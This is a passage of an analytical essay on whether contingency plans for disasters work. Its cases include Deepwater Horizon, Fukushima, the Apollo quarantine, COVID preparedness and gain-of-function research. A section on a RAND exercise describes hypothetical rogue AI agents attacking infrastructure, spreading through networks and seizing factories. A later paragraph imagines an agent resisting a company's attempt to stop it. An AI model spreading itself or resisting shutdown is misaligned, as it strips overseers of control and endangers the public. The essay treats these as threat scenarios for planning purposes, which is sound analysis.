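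Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm one dangerous model can do. The second test frees 171 harmless models but nearly doubles the number of dangerous ones that escape the stop, from 10 to 19. That is worthwhile if a dangerous model might leak some customer records, but if it might help somebody start a pandemic, it would be wiser to demand several different kinds of evidence before lifting the stop. The calculation also holds only if the second team's mistakes are independent of the developer's. If the second team uses the developer's test, it will misjudge the same models and add very little.

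People are more willing to impose a restriction when there is a way to lift it. An official who can lift a shutdown the next morning needs less evidence to order one than an official whose order might last for years, and a company is less likely to fight it in court. But the restricted party must be able to meet the condition for lifting it. LILCO could not supply the county's police, however much it spent on its plan. The biologists of 1974, by contrast, could do the experiments that would show whether they had been wrong.

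## Have contingency plans worked when they were needed?

Nobody ever carried out the evacuation plan for Shoreham, because the reactor never went into commercial service. Most contingency plans are never used either, so the officials who approve them usually have only the document to judge. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the American sociologist Lee Clarke argued that many of these plans would be useless in an emergency. He called them "fantasy documents", which organisations write to persuade people that a danger is under control and fill with promises that nobody has ever had to keep.

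The idea came to Clarke in Alaska, after the oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there in 1989. *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, an essay for the book's publisher, describes how Clarke found that the town of Valdez had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. The oil industry did have a plan for a spill of 200,000 barrels. It assumed that skimmers would collect a quarter of the spilled oil from the water and that clean-up crews would recover 94% of whatever reached the shore. No real spill had gone like that. The planners had taken assumptions that hold for a small spill in sheltered water and applied them to a huge one.

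In a review of Clarke's book in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, Guillén (2001) cites the US Postal Service's plan for delivering mail after a nuclear war. Members of Congress asked who would be left to write letters or pay bills. Guillén also points out that regulators, courts, local governments and protesters all demand plans, so a company has to produce one even if it has no idea how to handle a disaster. Clarke also describes disasters that realistic plans made less severe.

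If Clarke is right, plans should fail in ways that people could have noticed beforehand. Official inquiries are the best place to check. But *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (Birkland, 2009) argues that reports on the "lessons learned" from a disaster are often fantasy documents too, produced to prove that some authority has done something. Inquiries are therefore probably more reliable about what went wrong than about whether anyone has fixed it.

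### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people. BP's Macondo well, about 1,500 metres below the surface, then leaked oil until 15 July.

BP had a government-approved response plan for the whole Gulf, and its mistakes soon became famous. *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus*, in the Christian Science Monitor, reports that the 582-page plan listed walruses as local wildlife and gave as an expert contact a professor who had died in 2005. The campaign group PEER found, in *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?*, that the web address for one of BP's main equipment suppliers led to a Japanese home shopping site. Four other oil companies had filed nearly identical plans that also listed walruses, according to the Center for Progressive Reform.

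These mistakes suggest that no official read the plan closely, but they don't explain why the response went badly. The Coast Guard's *BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Incident Specific Preparedness Review* (2011) shows that BP had imagined a much bigger spill than the one that occurred, so underestimating the size doesn't explain it either.

| Quantity | Barrels of oil per day |
|---|---|
| Worst case in BP's plan for the Gulf | 250,000 |
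| Worst case that BP gave for the Macondo well | 162,000 |
| Actual flow at the start | about 60,000 |
| Skimming capacity that BP listed | 492,000 |

On paper, BP's contractors could skim about eight times as much oil as the well was releasing, but they skimmed about 3% of the 4.9 million barrels that escaped, or roughly 1,700 barrels a day. Burning removed another 5%, and chemicals dispersed 8%. Reviewers found the official method of rating skimmers "highly inaccurate and unreliable". For example, the authorities kept skimmers out of a five-mile safety zone, where the oil was coming up, because so many vessels had crowded around the well.

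The plan also assumed a leak that would end fairly soon. Federal rules required BP to show how it would support a response for 30 days. At 250,000 barrels a day, that would have been 7.5 million barrels, still more than the well released in nearly three months. But the rules didn't require BP to explain how it would stop the flow, and PEER noted that the plan never discussed it. The only tested method was to drill a relief well, which takes months, according to *BP's Role*, a page on the website of IADC, a drilling contractors' association. BP completed its relief well in September.

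Engineers did much better with equipment that was not in the plan. After the leak began, they designed devices and fitted them to the broken pipe and the valves on the sea floor, which captured about 17% of the oil. During the leak, Clarke defined a successful response as one that recovers 20% of the oil, observed that nobody had ever managed this on open water, and predicted that BP wouldn't either. Skimming and capture at the well together recovered almost exactly 20%. But most of that oil was captured before it reached open water, so Clarke was right about the methods BP had planned to use.

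Officials also took a long time to find out how much oil was leaking. They announced a flow of 1,000 barrels a day on 24 April and 5,000 on 28 April, and kept the second figure for a month. BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) has a chart for estimating a spill from the colour of the slick, which is useful for a thin film on the surface but not for a jet of oil and gas on the sea floor. The reviewers heard that the low estimates made no difference to skimming and other surface work, but they thought the estimates may have left the engineers with too little dispersant at the well and too little capacity to handle the captured oil. In June BP promised that by the middle of the month it would be able to collect 20,000 to 28,000 barrels a day, but the well was releasing more than 50,000.

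Many of the Coast Guard staff who directed the response had never seen BP's plan. The Coast Guard review also found that successful prevention had made large spills rare, so few officers had experienced one. They did have a general command system that American emergency services use for all kinds of incidents, and most accounts agree that it worked well. It helped that people had used it many times before, though never for a blowout like this.

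### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and a tsunami about 14 metres high then disabled nearly all of its backup generators. Without cooling, three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament set up an independent commission, which interviewed 1,167 people and reported in July 2012. It called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen.

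BP wrote an unrealistic plan for a disaster, but in Japan the claim that reactors were safe discouraged people from planning for one at all. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, resisted new rules on severe accidents because they might interrupt operations and weaken its position in lawsuits. If the company admitted that it needed better protection against a meltdown, opponents could ask why it was running the reactors without it. In October 2012 TEPCO conceded that it had feared new measures would make the public doubt the safety of its existing plants.

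The regulators went along with this. In the early 1990s Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission told operators that they needn't consider a long loss of all electrical power, because it was unlikely. It then asked the operators to write the justification for that decision. From 2006 the regulators and TEPCO knew that a tsunami above the level of the site could cause such a loss. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States had ordered its plants to prepare for the loss of large parts of a site. A Japanese regulator knew of these measures but did not share them with the operators. The parliamentary commission thought that the accident might have been preventable if the regulator had shared them and TEPCO had adopted them.

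So when the power failed, the staff had to improvise. They worked by torchlight from a severe accident manual with missing sections. The local emergency centre, about five kilometres away, could not keep out radiation, and officials had to abandon it. The government's annual nuclear drills had not included a severe accident or an earthquake, and participants told the commission that the drills had been useless. When officials ordered the first evacuation, only about a fifth of the people in the plant's home town knew about the accident. At least 60 patients from nearby hospitals and nursing homes died by the end of March, many of them during or soon after a badly organised evacuation.

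One of TEPCO's preparations did help at Fukushima. After an earthquake damaged another of its plants in 2007, the company built an emergency headquarters at Fukushima that could withstand strong shaking and had its own power and air filters. It opened in 2010, eight months before the disaster, and the staff ran the whole response from it. TEPCO had been willing to prepare for a failure it had already experienced and could no longer call impossible.

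The chairman of the Fukushima commission wrote in the English edition of its report that the disaster was "Made in Japan" and blamed habits of obedience and group loyalty. The political scientist Gerald Curtis objected that blaming a culture excuses the individuals who made the decisions. Culture is also a weak explanation because American officials, whose habits are quite different, had approved a BP oil spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico that listed walruses among the local wildlife.

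### The Apollo quarantine

In 1969 nobody could be certain that the Moon was lifeless, and some scientists warned that returning astronauts might bring back microbes that life on Earth had no defence against. NASA therefore isolated the astronauts, their spacecraft and their rocks for several weeks, mostly in a purpose-built laboratory in Houston. It also had contingency plans in case the isolation failed. If the aircraft carrying the astronauts crashed, officials would quarantine the crash site. If microbes escaped inside the laboratory, guards might seal the building and even bury it.

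In *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?* (2023), the historian Dagomar Degroot concluded that NASA's quarantine arrangements would probably have failed if there had been any lunar microbes. The capsule was supposed to stay sealed until it was aboard a ship. NASA decided this might suffocate or drown the crew, so the capsule let out air on its way down and the astronauts climbed out at sea. In Houston, rubber gloves tore, drains overflowed and a steriliser sprayed four people with contaminated liquid. People who had been exposed joined the astronauts in quarantine, until there were 19 people inside.

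One rule allowed an astronaut to leave quarantine for a hospital in a medical emergency. But serious illness was also the most obvious sign that an astronaut had caught a microbe on the Moon, so the exception would have released the microbe in exactly the situation the quarantine was meant for.

NASA had plenty of warning that its quarantine for the first moon landing might fail. Inspectors listed 140 deficiencies in the quarantine laboratory in late 1968, and in a rehearsal the following March, containment failed in every part of it. The launch went ahead in July because President Kennedy had promised a moon landing before the end of the decade. Scientists on the committee that oversaw the quarantine objected but couldn't delay the mission.

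The National Research Council, in *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002), judged the Apollo quarantine a failure. A lethal lunar organism, it concluded, would have infected the Earth in two places, the Pacific Ocean and Houston. It blamed the schedule, some poor management and the staff's low motivation. Many of the laboratory's scientists were sure that the Moon was sterile and knew that the capsule had been opened at sea, so they saw little point in being careful in Houston. Many never reported their breaches. One obvious gap in a plan can therefore cause others, because people stop following the parts that still work.

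NASA's choice may have been reasonable, because it was weighing a definite risk to three lives against a disaster that most experts thought very unlikely. But NASA assured the public that it was taking every precaution, so the quarantine was partly a fantasy document in Clarke's sense. IFLScience's *After returning from the Moon the Apollo 11 crew quarantined* quotes Degroot's judgment that it "looked like a success only because it was not needed". Any plan could look successful for the same reason if the danger it was written for never arose.

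### Pandemic rankings and COVID-19 deaths

Inquiries into individual disasters can't show how often preparation helps, because governments mostly investigate failures. COVID-19 let researchers compare almost every country at once. In October 2019, a few weeks before the earliest known cases, the first Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first, with 83.5 points out of 100, and Britain ranked second, but both then had some of the highest death tolls among rich countries.

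Early studies found no sign that a high score protected a country. Haider and colleagues (2020), in *Epidemiology and Infection*, found that the index was of little use in predicting how quickly countries detected their first case or how many deaths per million they had reported by 1 July 2020. Its correlation with deaths was weak and positive (0.31), so higher-scoring countries tended to report slightly *more* deaths. In a regression, the share of people aged 65 and over predicted deaths, but the score did not.

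A much larger study in *The Lancet* (2022) covered 177 countries up to September 2021 and adjusted for several differences between them, including age. It too found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infections or the share of infected people who died. Countries whose people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections.

Comparing reported deaths is unfair to well-prepared countries because they tend to have older populations, in which COVID-19 is much deadlier, and to count their dead more completely. Here is an invented example, with deaths per 100,000 people. "Expected" deaths are those a country would have if people of each age died at the same rate as in a reference country.

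| | Younger country, poor records | Older country, good records |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 60 | 400 |
| Actual deaths | 200 | 400 |
| Expected deaths, given the population's age | 150 | 440 |
| Actual deaths divided by expected deaths | 1.33 | 0.91 |

The older country did nearly seven times worse by reported deaths but about a third better by the ratio in the last row.

Ledesma and colleagues (2023) made this kind of adjustment in *BMJ Global Health*. They divided the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, by the deaths expected from each country's age structure. They then compared the ratios with the index, allowing for national income. Better-prepared countries had lower ratios (coefficient −0.21, 95% confidence interval −0.35 to −0.08), and chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

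The adjustment was sensible, but the result depends on which estimates of deaths are used. It disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths. For countries without good records, the Seattle institute estimates deaths with a model that uses the quality of their health care. If countries with good health care also score well on the index, the model may produce part of the link. Some of the researchers had also helped to produce the index. The study is a good reason to reject the idea that preparation was useless or harmful, but it is only weak evidence of how much preparation helped.

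The index also measures much more than plans. In the 2023 study, the category most strongly linked to lower deaths was the "risk environment", which includes political stability and infrastructure. That is closer to resilience in Wildavsky's sense than to a contingency plan. The United States ranked first overall but 175th for access to health care. A country can have excellent laboratories and a detailed pandemic plan while many of its people avoid the doctor because of the cost.

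### Cyclone shelters in Bangladesh

Preparation has saved lives in Bangladesh. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people, most of whom drowned when the wind drove the sea over low-lying land. The government and the Red Cross then organised village volunteers to pass on storm warnings and help people reach safety. But the country still had far too few concrete shelters in April 1991, when another cyclone killed about 138,000 people.

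Soon afterwards, Bern and colleagues (1993) surveyed 45 clusters of houses, with 1,123 people, for the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*. Almost 22% of those who did not reach a brick or concrete building died, while everyone who took refuge in one survived. The sample wasn't random, and the people who reached shelter may have been stronger or lived nearer. But these differences are unlikely to explain a gap between 22% and zero, especially since a solid building above the water so obviously protects people.

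After the 1991 cyclone, Bangladesh built many more shelters and recruited more volunteers. When Cyclone Sidr, a storm of similar strength, struck in November 2007, about 3,400 people died, roughly a fortieth of the number in 1991. The geographer Bimal Kanti Paul (2009) attributes some of this difference to a shorter flood and a less dangerous landfall site. But early warning and the evacuation of some three million people probably explain a large part of the difference.

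The plan was simple enough for people to carry out in a storm. Forecasters could see a cyclone coming days ahead, the trigger was a numbered warning signal, and the main action was to walk to a strong building. People had also practised, because smaller cyclones came every few years. A new technology offers few of these advantages. Bangladesh learned how to plan by trial and error, after two cyclones that killed more than 400,000 people between them. Bostrom ruled out that approach for disasters that nobody survives.

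### Rehearsing an AI disaster

AI has caused no disaster on this scale, so planners have to learn what they can from exercises. RAND ran "Robot Insurgency", its exercise about rogue AI agents, in four two-hour sessions over two months starting in spring 2025. Smith and colleagues list 50 participants in all, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

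At the start, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles by striking self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Similar reports are arriving from around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learn that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents are spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories, and they don't communicate.

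The participants most wanted to know who had attacked. If it was China, they favoured an assertive response to discourage a move against Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they would need China's help within days to lock down networks. They couldn't do both. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, so a planner could prepare these in advance.

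Every group wanted to switch off only the most dangerous machines, but none had a list of them or a quick way to coordinate with the companies that make and run them. The groups also wished they had backups for essential services and an existing line of communication with China about rogue AI. One group realised that the AI would probably have compromised the telephones and networks needed to organise a response. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. The federal practices of October 2026 fill few of these gaps, because they mainly cover a company's own tests.

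Exercises are a good way to find what is missing and which responses conflict, and they make people think through a bad outcome in detail. Chorev and Predd (2025) argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that American leaders could foresee many of the trends behind past crises but mostly failed to plan for the worst forms those trends might take.

A discussion can't show whether a response would work. The participants asked for a weapon against the rogue agents, but nobody in the room could find out whether one was possible. The designers also decided what happened, including that the government would identify the attacker within a week. In a real attack, identification might take months or never happen. The exercise had only four sessions, the participants were hand-picked, and the scenario changed slightly along the way, so the results can't show what officials would generally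 do.

An exercise is useful only if somebody acts on what it reveals. In 2019 the US government ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, which simulated an influenza pandemic that began in China. The exercise revealed confusion over which agency was in charge, and shortages of money and medical supplies. The draft report was ready in October, and COVID-19 exposed many of the same problems a few months later.

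In December 2019 South Korean disease specialists rehearsed a case in which a family returns from China with an unknown pneumonia. Reuters reported that they used the testing procedures from this exercise when the first real patient arrived in January. South Korea also had other advantages. After a 2015 outbreak of another coronavirus, it had changed the law to allow quick approval of new tests. The exercise probably helped because the participants were the people who would do the testing and already had the authority to use the results.

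### What separated the plans that worked

These cases are too few and too varied to prove a general rule, but they do rule out some easy ways of judging a plan. BP's plan was long, met the regulations and assumed a spill much worse than the real one. The United States had the highest preparedness score in the world. Planning for a severe scenario or scoring well with assessors is of little use unless the response itself works.

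The most consistent difference between plans that worked and plans that failed is whether people had already done what the plan required, in conditions like those of the emergency. Bangladeshi villagers had walked to shelters before, and American officials had used their command system in many other emergencies. BP's contractors had never skimmed anything close to 492,000 barrels a day from the open sea. The National Oil Spill Commission, which President Obama appointed after the spill, similarly recommended that before deciding whether drilling in the Arctic was appropriate, the government make sure companies had demonstrated their ability to respond in the Arctic itself.

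It also matters who can act on a failed test. NASA's rehearsal was realistic and revealed the faults in time, but nobody responsible for the quarantine could postpone the launch. In Japan, the companies that would have had to pay for better protection wrote the argument that it wasn't needed. The volunteers in Bangladesh, by contrast, lived in the villages that would flood, so they had a strong reason to make sure the plan worked.

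General-purpose preparations often did better than specific ones. TEPCO built its emergency headquarters with earthquakes in mind, and it served just as well in a meltdown. At Macondo, engineers captured more oil with improvised devices than the planned skimmers collected. Specific plans can still help, since BP could have built and tested such devices before it drilled, and might then have captured far more oil.

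An AI company could pass a test like the one proposed for the Arctic, at least for the early stages of an incident. It could let outsiders watch it try to stop an agent that is doing its best to keep running, on the kind of computers the company normally uses, and agree to suspend the project if the attempt fails. Nobody can run such a test of a plan for recovering a model that has copied itself around the world, because releasing one for practice would be too dangerous.

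## Can preparing for failure make things worse?

Releasing a dangerous AI model to practise catching it would be an extreme case of preparation causing the disaster. Preparation can also do harm less obviously, through moral hazard, if people take less care because they think a remedy exists. Economists borrowed the term from insurers, who worried that customers with fire insurance would be careless with fire.

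Some relaxation is sensible. A family with a good sprinkler system can worry less about candles, since a fire would destroy less. It becomes a problem when people relax more than the remedy justifies, either because they overrate the remedy or because most of the damage would fall on somebody else.

Suppose a company's work has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that would cost society 500, of which the company would have to pay 250. The company can halve that chance by spending 10 on a precaution. That saves it 5% of 250, or 12.5, so it spends the money. The government then prepares a plan, at a cost of 5, that would prevent 150 of the damage the company would have paid for. The precaution now saves only 5% of 100, or 5, so the company drops it.

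| | Cost of precaution | Cost of plan | Expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 10 | 0 | 5% of 500 = 25 | 35 |
| Plan, and the company keeps its precaution | 10 | 5 | 5% of 350 = 17.5 | 32.5 |
| Plan, and the company drops its precaution | 0 | 5 | 10% of 350 = 35 | 40 |

Charging the company for the plan wouldn't change its decision, because it would owe the same 5 whether or not it took the precaution. The government would have to require the precaution, or charge less to companies that take it.

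A plan that doesn't work is worse still, because people become less careful the more they trust a plan, whether or not it would limit the damage. A plan written mainly to reassure, like BP's for the Gulf of Mexico, can therefore make people more careless without protecting them any better.

### Experiments with a remedy for warming

The best experiments on moral hazard from an emergency plan are about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The best-known version would spray fine particles into the stratosphere, as a large volcanic eruption does. This might lower temperatures within about a year, but it would leave the carbon dioxide in the air, so the oceans would keep getting more acidic. Cutting emissions would still be necessary, and many critics fear that people who hear about geoengineering will lose interest in doing so.

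Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2015), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, were the first to test this fear with real money. They gave 658 Germans €10 each to keep or spend on carbon offsets at €1 apiece. Participants who had read about aerosol injection bought 4.6 offsets on average, compared with 4.0 for those who had read only about climate change and 4.2 for those who had read a longer text about climate change.

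Chance could explain those differences. But after adjusting for things like education and a sense of moral obligation, Merk and colleagues estimated that reading about the particles raised purchases by about 0.8 offsets (p = 0.011). The adjustment is questionable because participants answered the questions about obligation after reading the text, which might have changed their answers. The unadjusted comparison is safer, and its margin of error runs from roughly 0.1 fewer offsets to 1.3 more. That is weak evidence that people bought more offsets, but fairly good evidence that they didn't buy many fewer.

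An American experiment had a similar result. In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?* (2021), Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues asked 1,571 adults how they would vote on a hypothetical carbon tax that would cost the average person $10 a month. Support was 65.5% among those who had read nothing about geoengineering and 68.7% among those who had read about it. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.172). It rose to 3.5 percentage points and became significant (p = 0.040) when the researchers adjusted for participants' other answers, some of which they gave after the reading. Nearly all the increase was among people with egalitarian or communitarian views.

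More recent work mostly finds no effect in either direction. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) tested 2,284 Americans, again with money at stake, and found no significant change in support for cutting emissions. An April 2024 survey of 2,509 US residents gave some of them a balanced account of the particles' risks and benefits. This didn't significantly change their support for eight climate policies, but it did make them slightly less confident (by 0.14 standard deviations) that technology could solve the problem without emission cuts, which is the opposite of complacency. A Facebook experiment with about 340,000 people also found little or no effect, except when the messages or the messengers were extreme.

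Ordinary people don't seem to relax much when they hear of a risky, unproven remedy. Many find the idea alarming, and some conclude that the problem must be worse than they thought.

### Leaders who expect carelessness

Fear of moral hazard can do harm even when there is no moral hazard. *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022) describes an online game in which five players tried to avert a simulated disaster. Four "citizens" each had 100 tokens, worth a cent apiece, and would lose whatever they had left unless they jointly gave up 160. The fifth player, a "policymaker" with 60 tokens at risk, could use geoengineering, which was free, could not backfire, and had a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% chance of averting the disaster by itself. The policymaker knew the chance, but the citizens knew only the five possibilities and whether the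 policymaker had used geoengineering.

The citizens gave about the same amount either way. They were right to keep giving, because if each gave 40, each kept 60 for certain, whereas if nobody gave anything, each would keep 100 only about half the time, an average of 50. But many policymakers didn't trust them. *Climate Games* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2024) reports that 99% of policymakers used geoengineering when it had the best odds and only 39% when it had the worst, although using it could only help. In a second experiment, hiding the five possible odds from some citizens made no meaningful difference to what they gave.

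A government might make the same mistake with AI by refusing to prepare a contingency plan for fear that the plan would make developers reckless. But the game can't show whether that refusal would be a mistake, because the players, unlike AI developers, had no reason to want the disaster-causing activity to continue.

### Why companies and governments may differ

The public gains little from a climate remedy beyond a cooler planet, but an oil company might gain years of sales and a government might avoid an unpopular tax. Merk and colleagues acknowledged that policymakers and interest groups might still do less because of geoengineering, even if individuals don't. In the online discussion *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions*, one participant argued that elites will probably decide the matter anyway, so reassuring results about public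 opinion are of little use in predicting what will happen.

Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026), in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, found some support for this worry in a group game. The prospect of geoengineering generally led players to cooperate more on cutting emissions. But they cut less as the technology became more effective and more certain, and the players who stood to gain most from it tended to reduce their efforts. The earlier experiments described a remedy that sounded dangerous, and if a plan's alarming flaws keep people careful, improving the plan may make them less careful.

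Companies also choose how to describe a remedy. Cherry and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which geoengineering did weaken support for emission cuts when the researchers presented it as a major solution. Most researchers use balanced descriptions, but a company that wanted to avoid regulation would use the optimistic one, even if its managers didn't believe it.

Banks offer some evidence about how businesses behave when someone else covers their losses. In a 2002 study, the economists Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache compared 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found that banking crises were more likely where governments formally guaranteed deposits, particularly where institutions were weak. Countries with shaky banks may be more likely to offer guarantees, so the guarantees may not have caused all of the difference. But the pattern fits the invented company above, and strong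 supervision seems to limit the damage.

The alarm that keeps the public careful can also discourage companies from preparing. The experiments suggest that TEPCO's fear of making people doubt its reactors was realistic, since people often worry more when they hear about an emergency measure. A company may therefore prepare too little when the public is watching, and it may also take too much risk once it has a plan.

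Mark Beall compares an AI kill switch to brakes, which he says are the reason cars go fast. He treats the extra risk-taking as a benefit. It may well be a benefit if the brakes work and the people who choose the speed would also suffer in a crash, but an AI company would bear only a small part of the damage from a global disaster.

### Flu viruses that spread through the air

Preparation can do harm even when everyone stays careful, if building a defence requires making the dangerous thing. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. Kawaoka's virus was a hybrid of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic strain. Natural H5N1 had killed more than half of the few hundred people known to have caught it, but it hardly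 ever spread between people.

The researchers and their supporters defended the experiments as preparation for a pandemic. Some virologists had doubted that H5N1 could ever spread through the air between mammals, and governments that shared those doubts might have stopped preparing for it. With the results, health officials could also watch for the same genetic changes in birds, and laboratories could check whether existing vaccines and drugs would work.

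Critics replied that a mutation can have different effects in different strains, so finding a familiar one would not reliably predict a pandemic. Officials also collected too few samples from birds to be sure of catching a dangerous strain in time, and an accident could start the pandemic that people feared. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause their work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The board changed its mind in March, and the journals published both papers in full that year.

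Estimates of the risk differed widely. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier calculated that his own laboratory would start one about once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the general record of infections in high-security laboratories, while Fouchier gave heavy weight to his laboratory's extra precautions. Many scientists suspect that a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial started the 1977 flu pandemic, because the strain was almost identical to strains from about 1950.

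### From a pause to a prohibition

In October 2014, after American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, the White House paused funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily spread through the air among mammals. This is one kind of *gain-of-function research*, in which scientists give a germ a new or stronger ability.

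The pause immediately affected countermeasure research. The NIH halted 21 projects but later allowed ten to continue, five of them on MERS. Ordinary mice don't catch MERS, so some scientists wanted to adapt the virus to infect mice so they could test treatments on them. That technically made the virus more capable, though in mice rather than people.

In *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, Herzog and Parson (2016) distinguish moratoriums that give people time to assess and manage a risk from those that mark a position in a conflict of principle or help parties bargain. The 2014 pause was mostly the first kind. It ended in December 2017, when the government replaced it with case-by-case review of the riskiest projects. Reviewers later approved new work by Kawaoka and Fouchier.

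COVID-19 revived the dispute because some people suspected that the virus came from a laboratory. In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that the order led to the suspension of 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

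The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, sets the current rules. Federal agencies may not fund research that has a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. These outcomes include making a germ spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. An independent body must review projects that might come close to this limit. The policy also contains a conditional restriction. If a funded project unexpectedly appears to exceed this limit, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The agencies' detailed guidance was due in mid-November, and the 2025 suspension stays in force until they have issued it and the review system exists.

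The policy doesn't prohibit developing countermeasures, but it can restrict experiments used to develop them. To learn how soon a germ might become resistant to a new drug, scientists commonly grow it in the drug and study the survivors. This creates a resistant germ, so whether they can use federal money for the experiment depends on how officials judge the possible harm. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would weaken the response to future outbreaks, as CIDRAP reported in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's strategy chief, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, told 虎嗅网's source that the policy could be both too loose and too strict.

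Agencies can ask for a faster review, within 30 days, of research needed to respond to a declared health emergency. This is sensible, but the declaration comes late for a countermeasure that takes years to develop. In *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Infection Control Today, 2026), the infection-control specialist Shahbaz Salehi argues more broadly that people can prevent outbreaks only by continuing to study the riskiest germs safely. But studying an existing germ is quite different from creating a new one.

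### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules come in a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A *mirror organism* would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but chemists can make some mirror-image proteins and DNA, which are useful because the body's enzymes can't easily break them down.

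Thirty-eight scientists, including some who had worked towards mirror cells, warned in *Science* in December 2024 that mirror bacteria could be exceptionally dangerous. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack them. The scientists thought such bacteria were at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody make them unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They didn't want to stop all work on mirror molecules.

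They also discussed countermeasures, some of which researchers can study without making a mirror organism. Mirror-image penicillin should work as well against mirror bacteria as ordinary penicillin does against ordinary bacteria, because the two interactions would be exact reflections of each other. Chemists could make the drug, and doctors could test its safety in ordinary animals. Some antibiotics, such as ciprofloxacin, are identical to their own mirror image and should work unchanged. Protecting forests, crops and wild animals would be far harder, and the scientists doubted that countermeasures could protect them adequately.

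The U.S. Government has since adopted part of their recommendation. The July 2026 policy lists creating mirror organisms as a prohibited outcome but leaves purely computational research largely unrestricted. It applies to federally funded research, so a privately funded laboratory could still try to create them. By September no government had passed a law against creating mirror life, and scientists disagreed about a ban, according to 虎嗅网.

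The line is difficult to draw because the parts are useful for both purposes. A laboratory that learned to produce mirror enzymes cheaply could make better mirror drugs, but it would also bring a mirror cell closer. The safest countermeasures to start with are probably drugs that ordinary chemistry can produce.

### A test for countermeasure research

These cases suggest two questions to ask before making something dangerous in order to defend against it. Can researchers develop the defence from models, parts or harmless substitutes instead? Would the result help an attacker or a defender more?

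Researchers can do a lot with substitutes for a live virus. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine from the published genetic sequence, without a sample of the virus. In December 2024, researchers at Scripps Research in California reported that a single change to a surface protein from the H5N1 strain in American cattle let it attach to human-type receptors. They used the isolated protein, which can't infect anyone. But a virus needs to do more than attach to human cells to spread between people. An experiment on one protein can't show that a virus spreads through the air, as Fouchier and Kawaoka's experiments with whole viruses did.

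Whether the result helps attackers more than defenders depends largely on how fast each side can use it. An attacker could copy a published recipe as soon as they had the equipment and skill, while health services would need months to make and distribute a vaccine. If nobody intends to make the vaccine, defenders gain almost nothing from the result.

A little algebra combines the two questions. Suppose that researchers have already done everything they can with substitutes. Write *a* for the yearly chance that the disaster happens anyway, through nature or an attacker, and *L* for the loss it would cause. Write *r* for the extra chance that the dangerous research causes it, whether by accident, theft or publication, and *s* for the share of the loss that the results would prevent. The expected loss is *aL* without the research and (*a* + *r*)(1 − *s*)*L* with it. The research reduces the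 expected loss only if

r < a × s / (1 − s).

If *a* is 1% and *s* is 5%, for example, *r* has to be below about 0.05%. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for one laboratory spans that limit, and even the low end would put ten laboratories above it. Fouchier's estimate would put even thousands of laboratories well below it. The benefit matters just as much as the risk. If substitutes can provide nearly all the defence, *s* is close to zero, and even a very careful laboratory may exceed the limit.

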